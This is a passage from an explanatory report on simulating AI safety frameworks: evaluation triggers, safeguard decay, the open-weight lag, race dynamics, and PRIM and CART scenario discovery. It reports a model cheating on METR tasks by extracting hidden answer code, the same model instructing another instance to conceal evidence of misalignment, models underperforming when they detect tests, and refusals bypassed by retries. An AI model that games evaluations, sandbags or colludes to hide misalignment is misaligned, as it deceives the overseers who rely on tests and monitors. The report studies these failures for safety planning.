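where *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take *β* = 1 and a suite whose hardest tasks last 16 hours. A model with a 16-hour horizon completes half of them, one with a 64-hour horizon 80 percent, and one with a 128-hour horizon 89 percent. The last doubling adds only nine points. METR's suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and with 31 tasks, luck in the choice of tasks alone can easily move a score of 80 percent by seven points.

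The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR needs some tasks a model can solve and some it can't to put upper and lower bounds on the model's ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and METR's confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, almost twice the distance between the developer's warning sign and the danger.

GPT-5.6 Sol was harder still to measure. METR (2026) detected more cheating by it than by any other public model it had tested with the same tools. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of its horizon depended on how it scored such attempts:

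| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest and lowest values are at least 4.6 doublings apart, and METR does not consider any of them robust. It still concluded, from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that the model was not far ahead of the state of the art. The simulation can copy this by replacing the test, above a ceiling, with an expert estimate that has a wide error, perhaps two doublings in either direction.

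The analyst should also vary the ceiling, the level at which the tests' sensitivity drops. In the model of Bova and colleagues, if the danger threshold lies above the ceiling, even the strong tests fail to detect that it has been crossed more than 80 percent of the time. Harder tests would raise the ceiling, but they are expensive to make. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, and each attempt at a 40-hour task can take a week of an expert's time.

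### One scale and no false alarms

The single scale of danger is a strong assumption. METR (2026) notes that time horizons are fairly similar for software and mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by sight, a difference of five to seven doublings within the same model. Separate scales for biology, cyberattacks and AI research, each with its own *k*, avoid part of the problem but still miss dangers that come from a combination of skills, such as long-term planning and deception. Bova and colleagues leave such combinations to later research.

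They also assume that tests never give false alarms. One could have arisen with GPT-5.6 Sol, because an evaluator who overlooked the cheating would have greatly overestimated the model. Benchmarks may also overstate what models can do in ordinary work. Naam calculates that, at 80 percent reliability, the horizons implied by benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those at Google.

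If each monthly test has a 2 percent chance of a false alarm, a developer has a 22 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Management might reasonably ask for a second test before halting anything, but if that test takes 30 days, it alone takes longer than the 28 days the developer has to spare. Bova and colleagues also warn of motivated reasoning, in which staff with a deadline dismiss a real warning as a false alarm and then look for evidence to justify doing so. The simulation can represent both cases as a delay in days between the first positive result and the trigger.

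Bova and colleagues do not expect their assumptions to hold in practice, and they found it too difficult to infer *k* from real evaluations. The analyst therefore has to guess *k*, and a range from 0.1 to 4 per doubling would cover cases from almost no useful tests to very thorough testing.

### The elicitation gap

Random error varies from one test to the next, but weak elicitation biases every test toward underestimating a model's capability. If evaluators underestimate it by *e* doublings, the trigger fires *e* × *D* days late, where *D* is the doubling time in days.

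A larger token budget can show how wide this gap is. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of research on hacking tasks, reports that researchers gave GPT-5.3 Codex 10 million tokens to retry tasks it had failed. Its 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, or 1.8 doublings. At 89 days per doubling, a gap of that size delays the trigger by 157 days. The developer then has 21 days of warning left for a safeguard that takes 150 days, so without a halt it faces 129 days of exposure.

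Evaluation results also depend on the harness, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Evaluators who use a poor harness will find a model less capable than it is for customers. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post, attributes much of the improvement in AI's practical abilities during 2025 to harnesses. METR lists two popular harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, among those it chooses from, although the post says METR doesn't test with them.

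The elicitation gap, *e*, overlaps with two other inputs. The improvement from a better harness belongs in *e* if the harness already exists and the evaluators do not use it, but in the gains after release, *U*, if someone invents it after release. An analyst who has already lowered *k* to allow for poor elicitation should not add *e* to account for it again. Models that detect a test and underperform on it also widen the gap, so in some futures *e* should grow with capability.

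A developer that knows roughly how wide its gap is can lower its trigger by the same amount. This restores the lost warning but causes more needless restriction if the gap turns out to be small.

### How long safeguards take and how long they last

The simplest model of a safeguard specifies how long the safeguard takes to build, how strong it is and how quickly it weakens.

Building times are uncertain even when the work is familiar. Suppose the safeguard takes 150 days in the median run, and between 100 and 225 days in about two-thirds of runs. If building times follow a lognormal distribution, whose long tail allows for projects that run far over schedule, the safeguard takes more than 178 days in about a third of runs. In those runs, it is late even if the trigger fires on the day the warning sign appears. Starting work early reduces the risk of delay. If the developer has done 40 percent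 of the work before the trigger fires, 90 days remain in the median run.

A safeguard's strength depends on what an attacker tries to do, so using one number for each safeguard can be misleading. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). The model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, even when testers used a published jailbreak, but it refused none of ten tasks that required it to develop working exploits for software flaws. A simulation should therefore give the model's refusals high strength against openly malicious questions and zero strength against requests to develop exploits.

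Attackers can also retry after a model refuses. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused hacking tasks, but that a few more attempts got past the refusals.

A safeguard that the developer never changes will usually weaken as attackers get better tools. One way to code this is to let the share of attacks that get through grow with the capability available to attackers:

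*q*(*x*) = *q*₀ × 2^(*δ*(*x* − *x*₀)).

Here *q*₀ is the share of attacks that gets through when capability stands at *x*₀, and *δ* sets the speed of decay. For example, if a filter lets 1 percent of attacks through at launch and that share doubles with each doubling of capability (*δ* = 1), it reaches a limit of 5 percent after 2.3 doublings, or 207 days at 89 days per doubling. If the developer starts a 30-day repair only then, the exposure lasts 30 days. If the developer starts when the share reaches 3 percent, on day 141, the repair finishes on day 171, before the filter would reach its limit.

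### Layers that fail together

Developers rarely rely on one safeguard. They may train a model to refuse harmful requests, and also filter its answers, monitor accounts and ban suspicious users. Whether the extra safeguards help depends on why each one fails.

A second layer of safeguards adds less protection when its failures share causes with those of the first. If two layers each fail in 10 percent of futures and the failures are independent, both fail in 1 percent. If a single cause is behind all the failures, both fail in the same 10 percent and the second layer adds no protection.

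Most real cases probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that each layer fails 10 percent of the time, that a shared cause disables both layers 5 percent of the time, and that their other failures are independent. Both layers then fail together about 5.3 percent of the time. Adding a third such layer lowers this only to about 5.0 percent, whereas three fully independent layers would all fail 0.1 percent of the time. In this example, removing the shared cause would reduce joint failures far more than adding a layer.

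The release or theft of a model's weights is a shared cause of safeguard failure. AISI points out that monitoring, filters and bans all require control over access to the model, so a developer can't apply them to copies that others run. Refusal training remains in the weights, but someone who has the weights can often reverse it easily. The simulation should therefore sample the loss of the weights as a single event that permanently sets the effectiveness of all these safeguards to zero.

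Safeguards may also fail together when developers use AI to supervise AI. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. If copies of the same model do the work and check it, a single flaw could affect both. An evaluation that triggers late can also delay every safeguard that depends on it.

### Rules for the actors

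Each actor needs a simple rule based on information that it could really have.

| Actor | What it knows | Basic rule | What to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own test results and its rivals' released models | Follow the framework when a trigger fires | Compliance, demands for a second test |
| Rival | The developer's latest release | Release a model when it is ready, and spend less on safety when behind | Distance behind, size of the cut |
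| Open-weight developer | Published research and rivals' releases | Match the frontier after a lag and publish the weights | Length of the lag, willingness to withhold a model |
| Attacker | Which models are available and what they cost | Use the model that offers the best chance for the money | Budget, skill, number of attempts |
| Government | Public incidents and any test results it can obtain | Act some months after an incident or an alarming result | Delay, powers, whether the rules cover open weights |

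These rules are cruder than the way any real manager or official makes decisions, but a reader can see why a simulated actor did something and can propose a different rule.

The developer has to estimate its lead from limited information. A commentator quoted by thezvi points out that AI companies have unreleased models that are more powerful than their public ones. If a rival keeps each new model internal for two months, a developer that compares its newest model with the rival's public one will overestimate its lead by two months. A compulsory halt or a waiver condition that depends on this lead may then apply when it should not.

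Attackers care about price as well as capability. In AISI's tests, a long attempt to break into a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so $1,000 buys 11, 21 or 840 attempts respectively. If the cheapest model succeeded in one of every 200 attempts on average, and the attempts were independent, 840 attempts would have a 98.5 percent chance of at least one success. The attempts may well not be independent, because a model that lacks a necessary skill can fail every time, so the analyst should also run a version of the simulation in which extra attempts do not help.

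Attackers may also exploit a flaw before users install the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. The simulation should therefore allow a harmful capability to reach attackers before a defense reaches its users, even if the defenders discovered the flaw first.

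The government's rule must specify which models it covers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a voluntary White House framework that reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly does not cover open ones so far. A simulated government with these powers could delay a closed model but do nothing about an open model with the same ability a few months later. Bova and colleagues suggest that a government could also require developers to increase capability in small steps. The analyst can code this as a cap on sudden jumps in capability, so that a test has a chance to reveal the warning sign before the danger arrives.

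### The open-weight lag

The safeguards on a closed model protect the public from a capability only until someone publishes an open model that also has it. That interval varies with the domain and how it is measured. Epoch AI found that, from January to May 2026, the best open models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones on its general index. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months.

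AISI measured open models' lag in cyberattacks at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, suggest a lag of about 4 months in cyber skills and 6 in general ability, whereas the other estimates put open models further behind in cyber. In October, Epoch put the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months.

A first range of 3 to 10 months would cover all of these. Its upper end may be too low, because AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some futures should therefore have a lag of a year or two after a sudden jump. AISI tested only cyber skills, so the lag for biology needs a separate range.

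The lag also limits what a developer's framework can achieve. If the lag is six months and the safeguard is five months late, the safeguard works for only one month before an open model offers the same capability without the safeguard. The simulation should count later months as exposure for the public, but not as a failure by the developer. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, so a framework that gives defenders early access to a dangerous model could be valuable even if its safeguards cannot delay the capability for long.

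### Competition and safety effort

Race models are mathematical models of companies competing to be first with a new technology. Bova and colleagues summarize several that apply to AI. In these models, a company has to trade safety against its system's performance, and whoever deploys first gains a large advantage. Under a wide range of assumptions, companies usually sacrifice safety, and their spending on it falls over time to some low level.

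Bova and colleagues apply the same idea to testing. In their simulation, money for new tests falls quickly as competition grows. The tests that early funding paid for still give accurate estimates for a while. Then AI models outgrow these tests just above the danger threshold, and the chance of detecting the crossing collapses. A period of accurate estimates could therefore mislead a government into thinking it understood the dangers well.

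Even a modest cut to safety staff can do a lot of damage because it weakens several parts of a framework at once. The developer with *k* = 2 has a trigger that is 45 days late on average, and its safeguard is ready 17 days after the danger arrives. If a close rival leads it to cut safety staff by a quarter, *k* falls to 1.5 and the trigger's average delay rises to 59 days. If building time is inversely proportional to staff, it rises from 150 to 200 days, and exposure increases from 17 to 81 days.

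It is uncertain whether companies cut their safety budgets when a rival is close. Bova and colleagues cite tentative evidence that they do, such as the limited time that leading developers gave outside evaluators in 2024. Anthropic's voluntary delay in November 2026 is evidence against this, since it had close rivals at the time. The analyst should therefore vary the cut from none to severe. If a framework works only when there is no cut, it depends on the developer protecting its safety budget during a race.

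### When the framework changes the arrival date

So far the capability has arrived on a date that the framework does not affect. In practice, a halt delays it, and limits on how staff use a model may slow the research that produces the next one. This means that the simulation cannot generate the arrival date first and apply the framework afterward. It has to move forward in short steps. With steps of one week, the capability at the end of a week is

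*x* + (7/*D*) × *f* × *w*,

where *x* is the capability at the start, *f* is the present speedup, and *w* is 0 during a halt on training and 1 otherwise. Each week, the computer goes through the same order:

1. Every actor's capability grows at the pace set the week before.
2. Evaluators receive the results of any test that is due, with its delay and errors.
3. Every actor applies its rule to what it knew at the end of the previous week.
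4. Unfinished safeguards advance, and working ones weaken.
5. The computer records exposure and needless restriction, then sets next week's pace.

Because decisions depend on the previous week's information, no actor can react to something that has not happened yet.

Limits on AI research could have a large effect, since METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to the use of AI. Infobae reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power is not the cause, and that Anthropic's researchers told METR they use the models mostly as assistants. A halt that only blocks release would let the researchers keep using the models this way, so *f* would stay the same.

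Suppose instead that the framework stops staff from using the models for AI research once the trigger fires. AI accounts for an estimated 80 percent of the extra pace in a 1.9-fold speedup. If the restriction removes that share, *f* falls to about 1.2. In the example where *f* = 1.9 reduced the warning from 178 to 94 days, the warning becomes 151 days, just enough time to build the 150-day safeguard. But the engineers who build the safeguard may need the same models. If the work takes 20 percent longer without them, it takes 180 days and finishes 29 days late, which is about half the original exposure of 56 days. A rule that exempted work on safeguards would do better, if the developer could enforce it.

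A halt may also delay the capability by less time than the halt lasts, because researchers can keep developing ideas while training is stopped and use them as soon as it resumes. In the earlier case of a developer that was five months late and halted for three, two months of exposure remained. If the developer recovers half of the lost progress soon after the halt, the halt delays the capability by only a month and a half, and exposure lasts three and a half months.

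The effect of a halt also depends on how other companies react. Suppose an open-weight developer is six months behind and the leading developer halts for five months. If the open-weight developer learns mainly from the leader's releases, the halt delays both, and the lag remains six months. If it makes progress independently, its model arrives only one month after the leader's. The case for a halt is much stronger under the first assumption, so the analyst should run the simulation under both.

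A framework's reporting duties can also affect the pace of AI development. Anthropic said its redactions from METR's report removed confidential data that might speed up other AI developers. This explanation is also convenient for a company that prefers to keep its data private, but the effect is possible. The simulation can include it by letting rivals advance slightly faster after a detailed publication. It should also let outside experts catch some faulty evaluations, since otherwise secrecy would always look better than disclosure.

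## Running the experiments and finding the conditions of failure

Once the simulation works, the analyst has to choose the futures, label the runs and search them for the conditions of failure.

### Drawing the futures

Eight uncertain inputs with five values each would give 390,625 combinations. Latin hypercube sampling covers each input's range evenly with fewer runs. For *n* runs, the computer cuts each input's range into *n* equal slices and draws one value from each slice. It then shuffles each input's values separately and combines the first value of every input into the first future, the second values into the second future, and so on.

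If software doubling times range from 45 to 390 days, four runs would include one value from each of four ranges of equal width on a log scale: 45 to 77, 77 to 132, 132 to 227, and 227 to 390 days. A thousand runs would include a thousand different values of the doubling time and of every other continuous input.

This guarantees an even spread for each input separately, but not for combinations of inputs. For example, the four runs may not include one with both the fastest growth and the widest elicitation gap. Moallemi, Elsawah and Ryan (2018) observe that researchers have written extensively about how to analyze exploratory runs but have given too little attention to how to choose them.

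### The same futures for every framework

Every version of a framework should be tested on the same futures, because otherwise one version can look better just because its futures were easier. Suppose version A fails in 120 of 1,000 futures and version B fails in 100 of a different 1,000. The difference is 2 percentage points with a standard error of 1.4 points, so it could easily be luck. Now suppose both are tested on the same 1,000 futures, and B prevents 25 of A's failures but adds five new ones. The difference is still 2 points, but its standard error is only about 0.5 points. The analyst can also examine the five futures in which only B failed. Calculating regret requires shared futures too, since regret compares each version with the best one in the same future.

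Each future has to include its random draws as well as its assumptions. If a random number decides how late a test reveals the warning sign, the computer should store that number and reuse it for every framework. It should also store the growth rate, jumps and ceiling, but not the arrival date, because a halt can change it.

Even when frameworks are tested on the same futures, the analyst's choice of those futures still affects the results. *Impact of scenario selection on robustness* (2020) measured this effect on the Lake Problem, a standard test case about lake pollution. An option's robustness score varied greatly with the set of futures used, but the ranking of the options changed relatively little. One test case can't establish that the same holds for safety frameworks, but if it does, a developer can put more trust in a finding that framework B beats framework A than in either framework's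 score.

### How many runs, and what to do when failures are rare

The number of failures matters more than the number of runs. An algorithm can learn from a thousand runs with 100 failures, but it learns almost nothing if only four fail. An analyst can check how many runs are needed by starting with a large set, repeating the analysis on random subsets, and seeing how small the subsets can get before the answer changes. Bonham, Kasprzyk and colleagues (2023) use this kind of subsampling to find how many futures an analyst needs to rank policies accurately.

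Joint failures may be rare because they need several things to go wrong at once. If a framework fails only when three inputs are each in the worst quarter of their ranges, failures make up 1 in 64 futures, or about 16 in a thousand runs. If each has to be in the worst tenth, failures make up 1 in 1,000 futures, and a thousand independent draws would miss them about 37 percent of the time. Doubling the width of all three ranges by extending them toward safer values makes failures an eighth as common.

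If the simulation is fast, the easiest approach is to run it 100,000 times. Otherwise, the analyst can concentrate new runs where failures seem to be. *A dependent sampling approach to Scenario Discovery* (van Droffelaar, 2020) does this with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods in which each new sample depends on an earlier one. The computer tries a future near the current one and is more likely to move there if the result is closer to failure. In a safety framework, "closer" could mean fewer days between the completion of the safeguard and the arrival of the danger, so runs in which the safeguard is ready in time also help guide the search.

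The search can settle in one region of failure and never find another. In van Droffelaar's test with 50 inputs and two separate regions, a method that followed a single chain of samples found only one of them. It's safer to begin with an even sample, start several chains in different places, and compare what they find. The analyst also has to draw another even sample before calculating the share of cases that fail, because a sample that deliberately collects failures exaggerates how common they are.

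### Labeling the runs

Each run receives a 1 for failure or a 0 for success, according to the agreed definition and cutoff. It helps to label late triggers, inadequate safeguards and joint failures separately, and to mark a trigger as late even when a halt covers the gap.

The overlap between labels can reveal shared causes. Suppose the trigger is late in 300 of 1,000 runs and the safeguard is inadequate in 200. If the two problems were unrelated, about 60 runs would have both. If 150 runs have both, the problems probably share a cause, such as fast growth that outpaces the tests and also gives attackers better tools.

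To find that cause, the analyst searches for the conditions behind each label separately. A condition that appears in both results, such as a short doubling time, may be a shared cause. One that appears only for late triggers, such as a wide elicitation gap, has a more limited effect. The analyst can also search the 300 runs with late triggers for what distinguishes the joint failures from the runs in which a halt covered the gap.

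In *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016) give an example from climate research. They searched 286 runs of a model of the world economy for the conditions behind five kinds of future, one kind at a time. Two kinds had identical conditions on inequality and population, and differed only in a condition on people's behavior. The search found conditions that captured nearly every case of one kind, but only 13 of the 28 cases of another.

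Separate searches can also produce overlapping regions. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen consider this a problem for someone who wants a distinct story about each kind of future, but not necessarily for someone testing a policy. The overlap is useful to a developer because it shows where one repair may not be enough.

### How PRIM searches

The most common search algorithm in scenario discovery is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). It searches for a "box", a set of ranges such as a doubling time under 80 days and an elicitation gap over one doubling. It proceeds in small steps meant to raise the box's density, which is the share of runs in the box that are failures.

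Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs are joint failures. PRIM starts with a box that contains all the runs, so the density is 10 percent. For each input, it considers removing the 5 percent of runs with the highest values or the 5 percent with the lowest. With two inputs there are four possible cuts:

| Runs to remove (50 in each case) | Failures among them | Density of the remaining 950 runs |
|---|---|---|
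| Longest doubling times | 0 | 10.5% |
| Shortest doubling times | 14 | 9.1% |
| Smallest elicitation gaps | 2 | 10.3% |
| Largest elicitation gaps | 11 | 9.4% |

PRIM removes the runs with the longest doubling times, because removing them leaves the highest density. It then repeats the comparison with the remaining 950 runs, removes 5 percent of those, and continues until the box contains too few runs to divide further. The software keeps every box so that the analyst can choose among them.

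An early cut may turn out to be too tight once other inputs have been narrowed. PRIM can therefore finish by "pasting", which means widening the ranges again as long as the density does not fall. After the analyst chooses a box, PRIM removes the runs inside it and searches the remaining runs for a second region.

The algorithm is called patient because it removes only a few runs at a time. With cuts of 5 percent, it takes 14 steps to remove half the runs, so one poor cut does limited damage. Smaller cuts are usually better, but *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) notes that they sometimes lead PRIM to trim the ends of a range it should have kept whole.

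The slices also become very thin. Arzamasov (2019), in *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction*, shows how this affects the search. If PRIM removes a fraction *α* of the runs at each step and starts with *N* runs, then after *j* steps the next slice contains

*n* = *α*(1 − *α*)^*j* × *N*

runs. If the true share of failures in that part of the box is *μ*, the share that PRIM observes has a variance of *μ*(1 − *μ*)/*n*. With 1,000 runs and cuts of 5 percent, the first slice has 50 runs, but after 30 steps a slice has only about 11. If half the futures there are failures, the observed share has a standard error of 15 percentage points, and PRIM may easily remove the wrong slice. With 10,000 runs, the standard error is about 5 points.

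When simulations are slow, Arzamasov trains a random forest, a statistical model that combines many decision trees, on the runs already available. The forest then predicts the labels of many new futures, and PRIM searches those. In tests on simulations of an electrical grid and 32 mathematical functions, this reduced the simulation runs needed by 75 percent on average. The method helps when the forest's errors are smaller than the sampling noise they replace. If the original runs contain only a few joint failures, the forest may have too few examples to learn from.

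PRIM can also miss a combination of cuts that would look good only after the second or third, because it takes the best cut at each step without looking ahead. Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*, ran PRIM many times on randomly chosen inputs and combined the results. In tests on three published cases, the combined results held up better on new data.

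### Coverage, density and ease of interpretation

A box also has a coverage, which is the share of all failures that it contains:

coverage = failures in the box / all failures

density = failures in the box / all runs in the box

If coverage is low, the conditions leave many failures unexplained. If density is low, the framework often works even when the conditions hold. The two are related:

coverage = density × (share of runs in the box / share of runs that fail).

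If 10 percent of runs fail and the box contains 5 percent of the runs, coverage cannot exceed 50 percent, even if every run in the box is a failure. PRIM raises density by removing runs, and coverage drops whenever the removed runs include failures.

Readers also have to be able to understand and use the conditions. There is no agreed measure of this, so analysts usually count the boxes and the inputs each one restricts. Testing whether simpler boxes help people decide would take experiments with readers. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) cites advice to use no more than three or four regions, each with conditions on two or three inputs. Real failures don't always fit so few conditions. A tighter description needs more conditions or more boxes, and dropping a condition usually lets successful runs in.

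No single formula can settle this trade-off for every purpose, according to *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009). PRIM optimizes only density. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (Kwakkel, 2018) points out that the analyst considers coverage and ease of interpretation afterward, when selecting a box.

### The Bryant and Lempert example

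Bryant and Lempert published the best-known example of scenario discovery in 2010. They examined a proposal for the United States to get 25 percent of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025, and looked for conditions that would make it unacceptably expensive. They used a Latin hypercube sample to vary nine uncertain inputs across 882 model runs, and costs were unacceptable in 89 of them.

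The Exploratory Modeling Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* repeats the analysis with the original data. The workbench, often called the EMA Workbench, is a free software package with tools for running exploratory models and searching the results. Its tutorial uses PRIM with cuts of 10 percent:

| Box | Inputs restricted | Runs | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
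| First box PRIM returns | 6 | 45 | 45 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Looser box from the same search | 4 | 87 | 67 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| The looser box without its weakest condition | 3 | 95 | 68 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

Every run in the first box is a failure, but the box takes six conditions to describe and leaves out 44 of the 89 failures. A planner who prepared only for those six conditions would be unprepared for about half of the expensive futures.

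The last box has three conditions. Cheap biomass is scarce (less than about 756 million tons, from a range of 450 to 1,000), biomass from the backup source costs at least $150 a ton, and drivers hardly reduce their fuel use when prices rise. Someone could explain this to a legislator in one sentence, but the box also includes 27 runs in which the policy is affordable.

For a safety framework, the choice depends on how the developer will use the conditions. If they will serve as a warning to start work on a safeguard early, the looser box is better, because a false alarm wastes some engineering time while a missed failure could mean months of exposure. If they would trigger an expensive halt, the developer might reasonably want a higher density.

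PRIM then searched the 787 runs outside the three-condition box, which included the 21 remaining failures, but found no second region that met the 0.8 threshold. The highest value was 0.35. The tutorial calls this figure coverage, but it is probably density, because 17 failures in 48 runs gives exactly the reported value, while no whole number of failures divided by 21 does. The remaining failures seem to be scattered, or to depend on combinations that 21 cases are too few to reveal. The policy still fails in 2.7 percent of the runs outside the box, so being outside it does not make the policy safe.

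### Classification trees

The main alternative to PRIM is CART, short for Classification and Regression Trees, the family that includes the regression tree in Sytsma's growth study. It splits the runs with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the doubling time is below 80 days. It chooses each question to make the resulting groups as uniform as possible, usually by reducing Gini impurity. For a group in which a share *f* of runs are failures, this is

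1 − *f*² − (1 − *f*)² = 2*f*(1 − *f*),

which is 0 when all the runs have the same label and 0.5 when half of them are failures.

On the energy data, CART produced eight groups. The group with the most failures had only two conditions, an expensive backup source and drivers who barely respond to prices. It contained 54 of the 89 failures at a density of 0.64. Adding the next most useful group raised coverage to 0.83 but lowered density to 0.57. Neither group used the scarcity of cheap biomass, which was one of PRIM's three conditions.

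CART also found three groups with no failures, which together contained 618 of the 882 runs. PRIM does not look for such groups. They show a developer where the framework already works and may not need repair. A group with no failures in the sample could still contain failures that were not sampled, especially if the group is small.

Researchers disagree somewhat about which algorithm to prefer. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen found neither clearly better and suggest running several and combining the results. In a newer comparison, ter Horst and colleagues still prefer PRIM, mainly because CART tends to split one region into several and offers a single fixed answer, whereas PRIM lets the analyst choose from a series of boxes. Running both takes little extra effort once the simulations are done, and a condition deserves more confidence if both algorithms find it.

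### Failures that unfold over time

A single label can hide differences in when a failure happens. For example, two runs might each have 60 days of exposure. In one, the trigger is late and the safeguard is missing for 60 days in a row. In the other, attackers get past the filter six times and each repair takes ten days. An earlier trigger would help in the first run but not in the second. If the label depended only on whether the safeguard was working on the last day of the simulation, both runs might count as successes.

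Steinmann (2018), in *Behavior-Based Scenario Discovery*, argues that simple thresholds can lump together weaknesses that need different remedies. Steinmann instead uses an algorithm to group runs whose results follow similar curves over time, then runs PRIM on each group. For a framework, the curves could show weekly exposure, so that long gaps and repeated short ones would probably fall into different groups.

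*Simulation-based generation and analysis of multidimensional future scenarios with time series clustering* (Steinmann, van der Zwet and Keijser, 2024) extends this to several results at once, using a model of an imaginary protest movement that could turn violent. A developer could group runs by both exposure and needless restriction, which would separate runs where the framework acts late from runs where it alternates between halting too much and too little. The groups may not come from distinct conditions, so Steinmann and colleagues recommend checking whether they do after the search.

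Steinmann's thesis presents grouping as a way to remove subjective judgment from the analysis. This claim seems too strong, because the analyst still chooses the grouping algorithm and the number of groups. The algorithm also does not distinguish dangerous curves from safe ones. A sensible compromise is to apply the agreed definition of failure first, then group only the failed runs.

### Checking whether the conditions are real

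PRIM will find a box even in random data, so the analyst needs to check its results. The first check is resampling, which means repeating the search on random selections of the runs and counting how often each input appears in the resulting box. The workbench's tutorial did this ten times for the four-condition box. Biomass supply, the backup price and drivers' response to prices appeared every time. The cost of producing biofuel appeared nine times, two other inputs appeared twice, and the remaining three never appeared.

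Production cost looks like a real condition by this measure, but not by a second one, the quasi-p-value, which estimates the probability that PRIM restricted an input by chance. Without the condition on production cost, the box has 95 runs and 68 failures, a density of 71.6 percent. With it, the box has 87 runs and 67 failures. If 87 runs each had an independent 71.6 percent chance of failing, at least 67 would fail about 16 percent of the time. Chance could therefore explain most of what the condition adds, so the tutorial drops it. The quasi-p-values of the other three conditions are all below 0.00001.

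The two checks can disagree because the resampled sets share many of the same runs, so a misleading pattern in those runs is likely to return in most of the searches. Even a low quasi-p-value overstates the evidence. An ordinary p-value is valid only if the condition was chosen before anyone saw the data, but PRIM chose it after comparing many possible cuts.

The analyst can avoid this problem by fixing the conditions, then drawing and simulating new futures that PRIM did not use. The analyst can check density with little compute by drawing 200 futures from inside the box. If the true density is 72 percent, about 144 of them should fail, with a standard error of around six. If only 110 fail, PRIM partly fitted the noise in the original runs. Checking coverage requires a new sample from the full ranges, because coverage also depends on failures outside the box.

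This check matters most for small boxes with perfect scores. If the true density of the six-condition box were 94 percent, a random sample of 45 cases from it would still all be failures about 6 percent of the time. PRIM picked the box for its high density, which makes a perfect score by chance more likely.

### Diagonal boundaries

Each side of a PRIM box limits a single input, but the boundary between success and failure often depends on a sum of inputs. For example, a trigger is too late when the delay in testing plus the building time exceeds the warning time, so a long delay is harmless if building is quick enough.

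Suppose a developer has 180 days of warning, the delay varies evenly from 0 to 40 days, and the building time varies evenly from 120 to 160. On a graph of the two, the failures form a triangle in one corner:

| Condition on delay | Condition on building time | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 30 days | Over 150 days | 50% | 100% |
| Over 26 days | Over 146 days | 82% | 84% |
| Over 20 days | Over 140 days | 100% | 50% |

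More runs cannot improve these numbers, because a box cannot match the shape of a triangular failure region. Ter Horst and colleagues found something similar when they tested algorithms on 10,000 points where the failures formed a tilted rectangle. PRIM's single box had 79 percent coverage and 80 percent density. CART used three boxes, stepped along the slope, and reached 70 percent coverage and 86 percent density.

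Some algorithms can tilt their boundaries. One that ter Horst and colleagues tested achieved 80 percent coverage and 84 percent density on the rectangle, slightly better than PRIM, but it split the rectangle into two regions with conditions that were hard to explain. PCA-PRIM, a version of PRIM, rotates the data before searching. Its conditions apply to weighted sums of inputs, such as 0.6 times the building time minus 0.4 times the rival's distance, and a manager may not know how to act on them.

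In a safety framework, the analyst usually knows which quantities add together, and can give PRIM their sum as an extra input. "Delay plus building time" is easy to understand and would describe the triangle perfectly. But a search that includes every term in the definition of failure will just return that definition. Sums are useful when they combine a few things that the developer can measure or change.

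### Separate regions

A framework may fail for unrelated reasons in different parts of the input space. For example, the trigger might come too late when growth is very fast, while the developer might have moved its safety staff to other work when growth is very slow. A PRIM box has to cover one unbroken range of doubling times, so a box that includes both kinds of failure will also include the moderate futures in which the framework works.

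Setting aside the first box and searching again usually helps, depending on the shape of the region. Ter Horst and colleagues tested a barbell-shaped region, with two round ends joined by a narrow bar. PRIM described the ends with two boxes, at 68 percent coverage and 93 percent density, and left out the bar. CART reached 77 percent coverage and 90 percent density but needed four boxes.

Labeling late triggers and inadequate safeguards as separate failures before the search begins can prevent some of this confusion, since they often come from different regions of the input space. Plotting the failed runs against two inputs at a time also helps, because two clusters with a gap between them are easier to see on a graph than in a table of coverage and density.

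### Yes-or-no inputs

Some uncertain inputs have only two values, such as whether management obeys the halt clause or which of two readings of an ambiguous phrase applies. To restrict such an input, PRIM has to remove one of the two values, which often removes half the runs rather than 5 percent.

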